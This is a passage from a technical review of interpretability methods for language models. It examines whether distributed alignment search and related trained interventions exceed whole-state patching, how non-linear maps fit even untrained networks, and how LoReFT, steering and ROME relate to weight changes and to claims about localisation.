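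Copying one location could miss information that matters only in combination with another location. So Tanyel and Ayvaz also copied each location together with one other part of the sentence and subtracted the effect of that other part. They used this value where it was larger on the training pairs than the effect of copying the location alone. At 4,300 locations, copying the whole state had no significant positive effect even by this more generous measure, but DAS still changed the answer. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect and nine in ten below 43%.

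Training a direction to match the total effect doesn't stop it from exceeding the whole state's effect inside the network, because most locations carry only part of the total effect. DAS trained this way with squared error exceeded whole-state patching by a median of 9% of the total effect, nearly as much as the 11% with cross-entropy. CDAS has the same weakness because it is trained to reproduce the source's predictions even at locations that contribute nothing to them. Of the 4,630 locations where the whole state had no significant positive effect, CDAS produced a significant effect at 3,720, while cross-entropy training produced one at 4,300.

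When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead used the whole-state effect at each location as the target for the squared error, the trained directions had effects close to it. They also showed that a direction can have a larger effect than the whole state without being trained. Summed over all locations outside the name tasks, a difference of means had 0.88 times the effect of the whole state, and the average gradient had 0.93 times. The direction halfway between these two had 2.11 times the whole-state effect, as expected from the geometry.

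### The role of attention

Much of the excess inside the network comes from changes in which positions the model attends to. An attention head scores every position and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. If a position has a weight of 1%, its score has to rise by about 4.6 for the weight to reach 50%. Smaller increases have much less effect, but a large enough increase makes the last token take in far more from that position than it normally would.

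The score depends on the state at the position being attended to, so the same geometry applies. If the states for the two inputs differ only along directions that the head doesn't respond to, copying the whole state leaves the score unchanged to first order. Copying only the component along a direction halfway between that difference and the one that the head responds to can still raise the score.

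To measure this, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the patches with all later attention weights fixed at their values from the base run. Summed over all locations, whole-state patching lost 10% of its effect, while DAS lost 39% of its effect and 58% of its excess over whole-state patching. At "cherished" in layer 10, the DAS effect fell from 86% to 9% of the total effect, which is what whole-state patching achieves there. Fixing the attention weights changes nothing at the last state before the output, because no attention layers follow it.

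The share of DAS's effect that runs through attention depends on the task. Fixing the attention weights removed a median of 57 to 72% of the effect, depending on the model, on tasks where one word licenses or rules out another much later in the sentence, but only 16 to 26% on subject–verb agreement. Tanyel and Ayvaz do not have a full explanation for this difference. Their formula for the change in attention scores predicts where the effect runs through attention no better than simple measures such as the distance between the two states.

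### The CausalGym ranking

CausalGym measures how much each method changes the log odds of the two answers in Pythia models. It takes the method's largest effect across the parts of the sentence in each layer, then averages over the layers. In Pythia-1b, DAS scored 10.74, a linear probe 3.66, a difference of means 3.17 and a random direction 0.03. Arora and colleagues concluded that DAS "consistently finds the most causally-efficacious features", but they also suspected that much of its lead came from having access to the model's outputs during training. Their controls with arbitrary labels supported this suspicion.

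Their tables also include whole-state patching, scored the same way. When a sentence starts with "No" instead of "The", the model should continue with "any" instead of "some". In one such task in Pythia-160m, the whole state scored 3.87, the difference of means 3.83, the probe 3.82 and DAS 9.28. In another task, where several clauses separate a question word from the gap it refers to, the whole state scored 0.02 and DAS 4.33.

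Tanyel and Ayvaz find that DAS has a larger effect than the whole state in 251 of 261 entries across all tasks and model sizes. The other methods exceed the whole state in only 112 of their 1,740 entries, and by very little. We would expect this pattern if the training objective is responsible, because DAS is the only method in the comparison that trains for a larger effect.

They also found that the released code swaps the token positions of the base and source sentences, an error that affects 19 of the 29 tasks. With the positions corrected in the five smallest models tested, the difference of means rose from a median of 58–78% of the whole state's score to 96–98%. Retrained DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as high as the whole state. The error therefore made the simpler methods look worse than they are, but it did not cause DAS's lead.

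A higher score might also mean that DAS had found a better place to intervene. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this by repeating the measurements in six models. At the places where DAS had its largest effect, intervening on the whole state worked about as well as it did at its own best places. So DAS scores higher because it outperforms the whole state at the same places, not because it finds better ones.

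CausalGym used a DAS map of Pythia-1b to trace how information about negation moves through sentences such as "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed". The map shows it moving from "No" to "that", then to "has" and finally to the main verb. Whole-state patching shows the same route, which supports the paper's conclusion. But the DAS map also shows a strong effect at "No" in layers 6 to 8, at 1.1 to 1.4 times the total effect. Patching the whole state there produces at most 6% of the total effect, and holding the attention weights fixed removes at least 97% of the DAS effect. By these layers the model has evidently moved the information elsewhere, although a DAS patch at "No" can still change the answer.

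### The sentiment direction above 100%

Tigges and colleagues looked for a single direction that distinguishes positive from negative text. They trained it on the adjectives in template film reviews and tested it on held-out adjectives. In Pythia-1.4b, their best DAS direction moved the logit difference by 109.8% of the gap between the negative and the positive review. Two- and three-dimensional subspaces scored about the same, at 110.4% and 110.2%, and a difference of means scored 73.9%.

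Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that their code patches the direction at every position of a layer. Copying the whole state at all these positions gives exactly 100%, so at 109.8% the direction had a larger effect than the entire layer. But this number is too imprecise to support a strong conclusion. It comes from the best layer, and the experiment used only 22 to 28 test prompts per model. A repeat with three starting points gave 114.7%, with a 95% interval from 85.0 to 137.4%, which includes 100%.

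In seven models, the repeated scores ranged from 79.0% to 198.8%. The highest came from Pythia-410m, and even its interval includes 100% after correction for the small number of prompts. This experiment is also a poor test of the theory, because the training changed only the adjective's state, while the published score comes from patching the whole sentence.

A more informative test used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of real film reviews that played no part in training. The learned direction moved the logit difference by 47.0%, while the simpler methods moved it by 17.8 to 30.8%. The direction therefore carries over to ordinary text, which is good evidence that it is related to sentiment. This result doesn't establish how much of its lead over the other methods is excess, and Tigges and colleagues themselves warned that DAS might overfit or take the state outside its normal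 range.

### Reporting the whole state alongside DAS

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports the effect of a learned direction.

1. Measure the effect of the whole state at the same location, alone or together with one other part of the sentence, and give its uncertainty.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of the whole-state effect. If the ratio is reliably above one, treat the excess as a result of the chosen objective, not as stronger evidence about the location.
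3. If the direction has an effect but the whole state has none, do not conclude that the network uses that location.

They also advise repeating the patch with the attention weights fixed. The check needs at most five patched runs per test pair inside the network, and no training. Here are their results for the film review, as multiples of the total effect:

| Location | DAS | Whole state | DAS with attention fixed |
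|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| "I" before "cherished", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | 0.01 |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1.00 | 2.98 |

At "sweet" in layer 8, the two effects agree, so the check gives no reason to doubt the DAS result. The ratio below one in layer 2 is not evidence against the direction either, because part of the whole-state effect may also depend on another word.

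A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can occur with a large excess or with none, because IIA depends only on which answer scores highest. If copying the whole state produces the right answer on every pair, a direction with three times the effect also gets 100%. Among the 1,103 cases with an excess at the last state, DAS was significantly more accurate than copying the whole state in 555, and both were 100% accurate in 317.

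### What an excess does not show

When a direction has a larger effect than the whole state, that is a reason to doubt that a larger effect means a cleaner representation, but the direction can still be meaningful. In the two-dimensional example, the direction with the largest effect has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the variable's own direction. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues trained had a larger effect than the whole state, and it passed their checks on which components write to it and which read from it.

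A direction can still be misleading even if its effect is no larger than that of the whole state. In the three-neuron network, the misleading diagonal has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so a squared-error loss with that effect as its target would not penalize it. Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge that their check measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction is that of the variable. They also leave open whether an effect that the whole state does not produce is an illusion or, as Wu and colleagues argue, evidence of latent structure.

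Whole-state patching is also the wrong reference for some hypotheses. In the tasks here, the patched model is supposed to give the source's answer. DAS is often used to make a more specific change, such as changing the country that a model associates with a city without changing the language. Copying the whole state changes both, so a good subspace should do better on such a test. The benchmarks RAVEL and MIB include pairs of this kind, and the failure of whole-state patching on those pairs is not evidence against a subspace that succeeds.

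The evidence is more limited inside the network than at the last state. The measurements there cover only single directions, and most come from models with at most a billion parameters. An effect that depends on three or more parts of the sentence together would not appear in the whole-state figure. The first-order theory is also less accurate inside the network. At 4,894 locations, at least one trained direction exceeded the theory's predicted maximum, mostly through attention.

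All fourteen models are base models, which have not had the further training that turns them into assistants. Every patch copied its values from a source input, so the measurements do not extend to LoReFT, which does not copy values this way.

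## High accuracy in networks that cannot do the task

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% does not guarantee that a subspace corresponds to anything the network has learned. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and three colleagues perfectly matched an algorithm for indirect object identification to untrained language models with random weights. Their alignment maps were more flexible than the rotations that distributed alignment search (DAS) normally trains, so the result does not carry over directly to DAS, but it raises the question of how much of a high score comes from the network and how much from the map.

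### Any algorithm fits any network

The paper's theorem allows the alignment map to be any reversible function. Under five assumptions, every pairing of an algorithm with a network has such a map under which the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network for all swaps of values taken from real runs.

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one after another. This holds for all finite texts.
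- No two inputs lead to the same hidden state at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has at least one hidden state from which the rest of the network gives that answer, without a tie.
- The network is deep and wide enough to lay out the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The first four are mild. For example, the paper proves that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second with probability one if rounding is ignored. Only the fifth concerns anything the network has learned, and it covers the network's answers, not how the network arrives at them.

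The proof builds the map one layer at a time. There are uncountably many real numbers but only countably many inputs, so the map can be chosen so that each coordinate alone identifies the input. For example, suppose the map turns the hidden state for input number n into the pair (n, n), where the first coordinate stands for the algorithm's variable and the second is spare.

Patching the first coordinate from input 3 into input 1 gives (3, 1), a pair that no input produces, so we can choose which hidden state it stands for. The pair identifies both inputs, so it determines what the algorithm would answer after this swap. If the algorithm would answer "true", the map back to hidden states sends (3, 1) to a state from which the network also answers "true". The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. Tiny changes to that state leave the answer the same, so there are uncountably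 many such states, and every pair can have its own, which keeps the map reversible.

The map is in effect a lookup table for the algorithm's answers, and the network contributes only the last step, from a suitable state to an answer. The fifth assumption is needed for runs without patching, where a reversible map has to return the original state, so the network's own answer stands and must be correct. In a patched run between two different inputs, the map supplies the answer. IIA counts only patched runs, so a network that fails the task could still reach a perfect IIA.

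The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that training would find it. The paper calls the construction a form of extreme overfitting.

### Alignment before training

To see whether training can find such maps, Sutter and colleagues repeated DAS with three kinds of map. The simplest selected individual neurons, the next was the usual rotation, and the most flexible were small reversible neural networks. The networks under study stayed frozen throughout.

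The main language-model experiment used four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The hypothesised variable was the order of the names, as in the experiments on GPT-2, and each patch replaced half of the mapped coordinates at a middle layer. Only the two larger models ever learned the task. With a non-linear map, the algorithm still fitted all four models perfectly when they were randomly initialised. It fitted the two smaller models somewhat less well after training.

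The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn the task around training step 3,000, but a map with eight layers scored close to 100% at every stage, even before the model's first training step. Maps with one or two layers reached that score only as the model's training advanced. The scores of rotations roughly followed the model's own accuracy and came close to 100% only in the fully trained model.

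With the smallest untrained model, the loss stayed flat between steps 4,000 and 6,000 of the map's training and then suddenly dropped. The language model was frozen, so only the map can have improved, which suggests that the skill came from the map.

The 100% result did not hold for every model. In a repeat with five differently seeded versions of the 410-million-parameter model, one version learned the task, but alignment failed even with a complex map. According to the paper, the suspected cause is a problem with the map's training.

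The paper also reports results on the equality task from the first DAS experiments, for a network with three hidden layers. Rotations scored clearly lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, a difference researchers would normally use to locate where the network computes the equalities. With non-linear maps, this difference disappeared and every layer scored close to 100%. In an untrained network, the most complex map still scored above 80%.

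For the algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object, accuracy stayed near 50% with every map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. The hidden states did contain the necessary information, since 1,280,000 random inputs all produced different states. The flexible map scored above 99% on its own training examples when there were 1,000 of them, but below 55% when there were 1,280,000. It was evidently large enough to memorise the smaller set but not the larger one.

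### The dilemma

A researcher who allows only linear maps assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, which an experiment might be meant to test. Without that assumption, almost any hypothesis can get a perfect score. The paper calls this the non-linear representation dilemma and argues that there is no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

Researchers encountered the same problem with probes. A large enough probe can learn a property by itself, so high accuracy does not necessarily show how the network encodes that property. Researchers proposed several ways to penalise or measure a probe's complexity, but according to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, none of them resolved the problem.

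*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* helps explain why the definition of causal abstraction can't resolve this problem. An algorithm that matches a network exactly still matches it after any reversible recoding of the network's variables. Any reason to prefer one set of coordinates over another therefore has to come from outside the definition.

In one experiment, a network had to decide whether the first and second of three equalities both hold, or the second and third do. One algorithm computes these two conjunctions and joins them with "or". A shorter one checks the second equality once, checks whether the first or the third holds, and joins the results with "and". The researchers trained the network to hold the first algorithm's variables in its second layer, so the correct answer was known, and then tested both algorithms.

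With rotations, the correct algorithm scored perfectly in that layer and its rival scored about 75%. In a network trained on the shorter algorithm instead, the correct algorithm again scored perfectly and the wrong one scored about 65%. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored nearly perfectly in both networks. This is good evidence for rotations, though from a favourable case, since the training had placed each variable in its own group of neurons.

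### Restricting the map to rotations

Defenders of DAS can reply that it never used unrestricted maps. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* makes this reply to the theorem, noting that its own map is a linear subspace. The reply is correct about the proof. Under a rotation, the patched state is always b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb), a fixed combination of the base and source states. Training can change the subspace, but it can't set the patched state independently for each pair of inputs, so the map can't act as a lookup table.

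It is an empirical question whether the restriction also leaves out real variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported in August 2025 that nobody had yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. Representing the days of the week on a circle is consistent with this, because a circle lies in a plane and a rotation can select a plane. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, however, do contain clearly non-linear representations. Sutter and colleagues, in their work on parasite features, see growing evidence of complex representations in language models too, and want researchers to try more expressive maps where simple ones fail.

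Rotations do not fit everything, as a failed search in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) shows. Dalton looked for the carry in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct while the model worked through four-digit additions in writing. The two problems in each pair differed in the carry into one column, and swapping that carry should have changed exactly one digit of the answer. Dalton trained Boundless DAS, which also learns the size of the subspace, on 1,024 pairs, separately for two versions of the model, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after all further training.

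| | After supervised fine-tuning | After all training |
|---|---|---|
| Learned dimensions, out of 4,096 | 2,137 | 2,102 |
| Exact predicted answer, 256 tuning pairs | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Exact predicted answer, 64 held-out pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| All other digits preserved, held-out pairs | 62.5% | 90.3% |

On the held-out problems, the swap worked once in 64 attempts for the first version and eight times for the second. Training could adjust about 4.2 million free parameters, since choosing r dimensions out of d involves r(d − r) of them. Dalton gives scores only for the tuning and held-out pairs, so the subspaces may have fitted their training pairs, but any such fit did not transfer to the held-out problems.

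The failure is weaker evidence about whether the carry is linear. A probe at the end of the prompt recovered an incoming carry with 71 to 74% accuracy, against 57% for always guessing the more common value. Two thirds of the way through the written reasoning, probe accuracy was 57 to 61%. Dalton also copied the whole states of eight consecutive tokens at a later layer, which requires no rotation, and this never produced the complete predicted answer in 64 attempts. The carry may not be stored at these places in a form that can be swapped. Dalton's possible explanations include non-linear features, poor locations, poor optimisation and the model not adding with carries in this sense. The test was also strict, because the model had to write the whole number correctly.

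In Llama 3.1 8B's two-digit addition, by contrast, a map slightly more flexible than a rotation seemed to find the carry, but removing the subspace it found barely reduced the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues take the general pattern to be that rotations fail on tasks that need more expressive maps, while more expressive maps are more likely to find spurious pathways.

Rotations can also exploit such pathways. Sutter and colleagues give conditions under which linear maps can find parasite features, and a rotation was enough for the patch in GPT-2 that ran through a block with random weights. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports that both the original DAS experiments and CausalGym sometimes found above-chance effects in randomly initialised models. In the paper's own experiments, a rotation occasionally scored higher than the network's task accuracy, which suggests that rotations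 may also partly learn the task. Restricting the map keeps the theorem from applying, but researchers still have to measure how much the restricted map can achieve.

### New names

The map scored perfectly in untrained language models even on sentences it had not trained on, but the names in those sentences also occurred in the training data. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, even a complex map found no alignment in the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model. In the trained model, the non-linear map still reached 100% and the rotation scored reasonably high.

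This is the best evidence that the two perfect scores had different causes. The map had probably learned something about the particular names in the untrained model, whereas in the trained model it could rely on a signal for name order that the model computes for any name. The paper therefore calls for generalisation to have a central role in causal abstraction.

Testing on new inputs rules out memorised answers, but it does not rule out a pathway that training has constructed, because a patch that turns one general signal into another can also generalise. For example, the misleading MLP direction that Makelov and colleagues found also worked on new names and sentences.

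### Arbitrary labels

A control measures how well a method scores when there is nothing to find. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced a well-known control for probes in 2019. They gave each word a fixed, randomly chosen label, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. A probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 90% on the random labels has a selectivity of only 7 points, and most of its success could be memorisation.

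Arora and colleagues adapted the idea to interventions in CausalGym. They kept the two classes of sentence but replaced the expected next words with unrelated ones. A language model would not normally continue a singular subject with one arbitrary word and a plural subject with another, so if a trained direction can produce these words, training the direction has created the connection. Their selectivity score subtracts the effect on the arbitrary words from the effect on the real task.

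Such a control mainly tests a direction's effect on the output. The sentences still differ in number, and the hidden states still reflect that difference, so the direction can use a real distinction between inputs while training gives it a new effect. The subtraction also assumes that training builds about as much of a pathway for the real task as for the arbitrary one. This assumption may overstate the problem, since there is less need for training to build a pathway if a suitable one already exists.

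### Random subspaces of the same size

Many recent studies compare the learned subspace with random subspaces of the same dimension. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of four-dimensional subspace in four language models. The first was meant to carry the category of the answer, such as city or sport. The second was meant to carry the preferred answer within that category, so patching it from "What is the capital of France?" into the same question about Spain should shift the model's answer from "Madrid" towards "Paris". They compared each kind with five random subspaces and with the whole state.

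The figures below are shifts in the model's preference, where 100% means that the patch moved the preference to its level on the source prompt. The ranges cover the four models and, for preferred answers, four categories.

| What the subspace should carry | Learned | Random | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | 9.1 to 45.1% | 0.0 to 0.4% | 9.2 to 100% |
| Answer category | 74.3 to 141.6% | −1.7 to 0.4% | 62.2 to 108.8% |

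The learned subspaces clearly have an effect that random ones do not, but nearly any trained subspace would beat the random baseline, including one whose training had created a new pathway. Random scores are close to zero because a random subspace with r of d dimensions contains, on average, r/d of the difference between two states. To first order, patching it therefore has r/d of the effect of patching the whole state, or about 0.1% for four dimensions out of 4,096.

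The comparison with the whole state is more informative. In three of the four models, copying the category subspace had a larger effect than copying the whole state, as is often true of DAS directions. Yoon and colleagues rightly warn that the whole-state effect is not an upper limit, because copying the whole state also changes other useful information. The ratio was largest in Llama 3.1 8B, at 141.6% for the subspace against 62.2% for the whole state. That ratio is also very uncertain, since the 95% interval for the learned subspace runs from 58 to 280%.

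*One mechanism for many mental spaces* shows that a random baseline can also be high. The paper examines how a model distinguishes a cup's colour in reality from its colour in a painting, a belief or a memory. In Qwen2.5-3B, patching either a random direction or a difference of means produced the colour from the alternative context in 58.3% of cases. A single direction trained with DAS reached 88.3%, and a four-dimensional subspace reached 100%. The paper attributes the baseline to leakage, since a patch of that size carries some of the other colour in any direction. It therefore counts only the margin above 58.3% as evidence.

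One random draw is not enough for such a comparison. In a related steering test, three random directions at the same layer changed the answer in 2% to 57% of cases. The study then used 20 random directions, and the effect of its hand-built steering direction fell within their range.

The study also offers evidence from transfer between context types. It trained eight-dimensional subspaces on one type of context, such as hypotheticals, and applied them unchanged to the others. In three models, the patch succeeded in roughly 79 to 92% of cases, compared with 28 to 38% for random subspaces of the same size and 25% by chance. On a scale where 0 is the random subspaces' score and 1 is the score on the subspace's own context type, transfer was 0.73, 0.89 and 0.71, above the threshold of 0.7 that the study had set in advance. The last figure is an average of three runs, which ranged from 0.66 to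 0.74.

In another test, the model had to either report a thing's colour or sort the thing by colour, for example by assigning blue and green things to Anna. In Qwen2.5-3B, intervening on a subspace trained on the colour reports changed every report but no sorting decisions. Intervening on a subspace trained on the sorting decisions changed every sorting decision and 32% of the reports.

The paper argues that a mere fit would not be expected to produce either result. The transfer is persuasive evidence against memorised templates, though a constructed pathway that carries a colour to the output might also work whichever phrase introduced the colour. The second result is weaker evidence, because two subspaces trained to change two different outputs would probably be distinct whether they matched the model's own concepts or were constructed by the training.

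### Untrained networks as a baseline

To measure what training an intervention can achieve by itself, a researcher has to train the intervention again in a network that lacks the relevant mechanism. Testing a random subspace of a trained network doesn't measure this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends that this retraining become standard practice.

The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper uses the term "dead salmon" for an analysis that returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its example is a version of BERT with random weights, in which some components of the hidden states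 correlated with the sentiment of film reviews at the 5% significance level. A probe on the same states also did better than expected.

A correction for multiple tests would remove those correlations. Effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network are harder to deal with. For these, the paper proposes a statistical test in which the researcher applies the same method to copies of the network with randomised weights and checks whether the trained network's result stands out. With 19 randomised copies, a trained network that is no different from them would come first only one time in 20.

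The non-linear maps would fail this test on indirect objects when the training and test names overlap, because they score 100% in both trained and untrained models. With new names they would probably pass, since only the trained model still aligns. In the paper's results for probes, the test removes some false discoveries and makes many remaining effects much smaller.

The claim being tested determines which parts of the model to randomise. A fully random GPT-2 would be a poor check on the misleading MLP direction, because it would also lack the attention heads that write and read the name-order signal. The direction might well score badly for that reason, which would make the real MLP look important. Makelov and colleagues avoided this by randomising only the MLP. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests partial randomisation as a baseline, along with partly trained checkpoints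 and random rotations of a representation.

The paper calls passing such a test "a low bar". A trained network can differ from every random one and still fit several incompatible explanations. If this happens because too many explanations are allowed, the paper recommends restricting them, as limiting the maps to rotations does. If the network contains several pathways that can each produce the behaviour, a narrower class of maps does not help, and the researcher needs more targeted interventions to tell the pathways apart.

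## Whether a trained intervention is fine-tuning in another form

On the construction reading, training an intervention is fine-tuning under another name. For LoReFT, algebra goes a long way towards settling this. Collecting the terms of its edit, h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh), gives

(I + Rᵀ(W − R))h + Rᵀb

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a state unchanged. The edit therefore multiplies the state by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. The matrix differs from I by Rᵀ(W − R), which has a rank of at most r, so everything it adds to the state lies within r dimensions.

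In the earlier example, R was (0.6, 0.8), W was (1, 1) and b was 4. The matrix Rᵀ(W − R) then has the rows (0.24, 0.12) and (0.32, 0.16), and multiplying the state (2, 1) by it gives (0.6, 0.8). Adding this product and the fixed vector Rᵀb, which is (2.4, 3.2), to the state gives (5, 5), as before.

### When the edit equals a weight change

Suppose a linear layer with weight matrix M outputs h = Mx. Applying LoReFT to h at every token position is exactly equivalent to changing the layer's weights to M + Rᵀ(W − R)M and adding the bias Rᵀb. LoRA also adds a matrix of rank r to M. LoReFT's one added restriction is that its update depends on x only through Mx. If M is an MLP block's down-projection, LoRA can respond to neuron activity in M's null space, but a LoReFT edit placed after M cannot.

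The parameter counts are almost the same too. At rank 4 and width 4,096, R and W have 16,384 entries each and b has 4, so LoReFT trains 32,772 numbers per edited site. LoRA of rank 4 on a square matrix of that width trains 32,768. LoReFT's totals are much smaller mainly because it edits few sites, while LoRA users typically adapt seven matrices in every block of a model like Llama 3.

LoReFT is also less similar to DAS than its formula suggests. DAS subtracts the base's coordinates because it replaces them with the source's. In LoReFT, W is unconstrained, so dropping the term −Rh leaves the set of possible edits unchanged. *ReFT* tested both versions on arithmetic problems with LLaMA-7B, and average accuracy was 42.9% without the term and 42.6% with it. Dropping the requirement that R have orthonormal rows gave 42.4%. The same trained edit can be described as overwriting a coordinate or as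 adding to it, and these results give no reason to prefer either description. Accuracy fell substantially only when the edit depended less on the input, to 37.1% when it set the coordinates to constants and to 31.3% when it added a constant vector.

Adding a constant vector, usually called steering, is the simplest case, because it only changes a layer's bias. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) write steering, LoRA and direct weight changes as versions of one formula, and vary the strength of each in two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. With all three methods, the model's preference for the target concept first rose in proportion to the strength and then levelled off, while its answers were most coherent and relevant near zero strength. The similar curves suggest that the model responds to the three methods in much the same way, though they don't show that the methods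 use the same directions.

A DAS patch is harder to reduce to fine-tuning. With a single fixed source s, it also multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix, I − RᵀR, and adds a fixed vector, RᵀRs. But the vector changes with the source, so no single weight change can reproduce the patch for every source.

### Selected positions and the skip connection

The equivalence does not hold for LoReFT as people normally use it. A weight change affects every token, but LoReFT edits only a fixed number of positions at the start and end of the prompt. The edit affects the tokens generated afterwards only indirectly. *ReFT* suggests that this is one reason for LoReFT's weaker results on arithmetic, where the model has to write out long solutions.

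LoReFT also edits the residual stream, which has no weight matrix of its own. After an MLP block, the stream contains x + W₂F(x), where x is the block's input, F(x) its neuron activations and W₂ its down-projection. The skip connection carries x past the block unchanged. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* that retraining W₂ can change only the second term, while a linear edit to the sum has to change both terms together.

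They illustrate this with a block that outputs x + F(x), where F(x) is x for positive inputs and zero otherwise. The block gives −1 for an input of −1 and 2 for an input of 1. Reweighting F can change the 2 but not the −1. Multiplying the block's output by a constant changes both, but always by the same factor.

On average, edits placed after the skip connection came within 0.2 to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% as many parameters. Combining such edits with weight updates did up to 3.8% better than either alone, but only when Adila and colleagues forced the two to use perpendicular subspaces. Without this constraint, both learned much the same subspace early in training. This overlap suggests that the task and the training objective determine much of what an intervention learns, whether it acts on states or on weights.

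The choice of positions and the skip connection affect which functions LoReFT can express, but they don't make LoReFT better evidence about the original model, because training still determines the inserted values.

### Rank-one edits to facts

The link between interventions and weight changes also holds for single facts. ROME, a method that Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, rewrites a fact by changing the down-projection of one MLP block from W_out to W_out + acᵀ. For neuron activations x, this adds (c·x)a to what the block writes to the residual stream. ROME chooses a and c so that the block gives a new output for one subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, while its other outputs change as little as possible.

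Makelov and colleagues looked for a one-dimensional intervention on the neuron activations that does the same. An ordinary patch is too weak, because its direction must have length one. They therefore let the direction v have any length and used zero as the source's value:

x − (v·x)v

This changes the block's output by −(v·x)W_out v. To match ROME, W_out v has to point along a, and v·x has to track −(c·x). The best solution has the form

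v = αW_out⁺a + u

Here W_out⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W_out, so W_out⁺a is the smallest pattern of neuron activity that W_out turns into a. The constant α sets its scale, and u is a vector in the null space of W_out. Since u doesn't affect what v writes to the residual stream, the optimisation can set u so that v·x responds to the right subject. W_out⁺a therefore acts as a dormant direction, used for writing, and u as a disconnected direction, used largely for reading.

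Makelov and colleagues compared the intervention with ROME on GPT-2 XL. They measured the rewrite score, which is the rise in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise. In layers 20 to 35, the intervention closely matched ROME in its score, in the direction it read from and in how much it disturbed the block's other outputs. When they removed u from v, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. However, they did not lengthen what remained of v, and a longer version might have kept some effect.

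Conversely, for every one-dimensional patch between two prompts, a rank-one weight edit exists that changes the block's output at the patched token in exactly the same way. The edit also acts on all other tokens, but this made almost no difference to the model's predictions.

A fact edit is supposed to change the model, so opening a new pathway would not be a flaw in ROME. Makelov and colleagues object only to the inference that a layer must have stored a fact because editing that layer changed the fact.

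### Editing where the fact is not stored

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, had already tested that inference on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's tokens so that the model no longer gives the answer, restores the original MLP states in a few adjacent layers, and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. They then edited each fact with ROME at nine layers.

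A strong tracing effect did not predict a high rewrite score. It would have if edits worked best where a fact is stored. The correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

One reason is that nearly all the edits succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. These high scores weaken the correlation as evidence, but they support the broader conclusion, because if edits succeed at almost every layer, their success cannot show where a fact is stored. Causal tracing may also be wrong about where some facts are stored.

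Hase and colleagues also made the editing task more like tracing by adding noise to the subject and training the edit to restore the correct answer. Tracing then predicted editing success somewhat better, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

### Truthfulness in randomly chosen heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, ran a similar test on a behaviour. They started from an earlier study that trained probes on all 1,024 attention heads of Alpaca to distinguish true answers from false ones. In that study, adding a difference of means to the outputs of the 16 heads with the best probes made the model's answers more truthful.

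Wang and Veitch found that the edit worked far better at the heads with the best probes than at 16 random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which at first suggested that the choice of heads mattered. But the edit uses a difference of means, which, like a probe, depends on how well a head's activations separate true from false answers. The edit was therefore bound to be weak at heads where probes fail.

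They therefore trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, using a rank-one LoRA update that could write only through those heads. They used data from TruthfulQA, 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and trained each edit to raise the probability of true answers relative to false ones. At the 16 heads with the best probes, the trained edit worked about as well as one that could use every head. But edits at random heads were often just as good, including at the sets that had seemed useless before.

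Of 24 heads chosen at random, 5 allowed a single-head edit as effective as training all of them, and none of the 5 had high probe accuracy. The heads with the most accurate probes had only a small advantage, on multiple-choice questions. Wang and Veitch conclude that successful edits provide "little to no evidence" that a location encodes the behaviour.

Each single-head edit writes to only one head, but its strength depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so it could use information about truthfulness that other heads carry. The experiment also covers only one behaviour in one model, and truthfulness may be too broad to have a location. Its result is still a clear reason for caution about LoReFT, which also trains an edit for its effect on the answers. It matters less for DAS, where the patch has to produce different answers for different sources.

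### Accuracy without a search for the subspace

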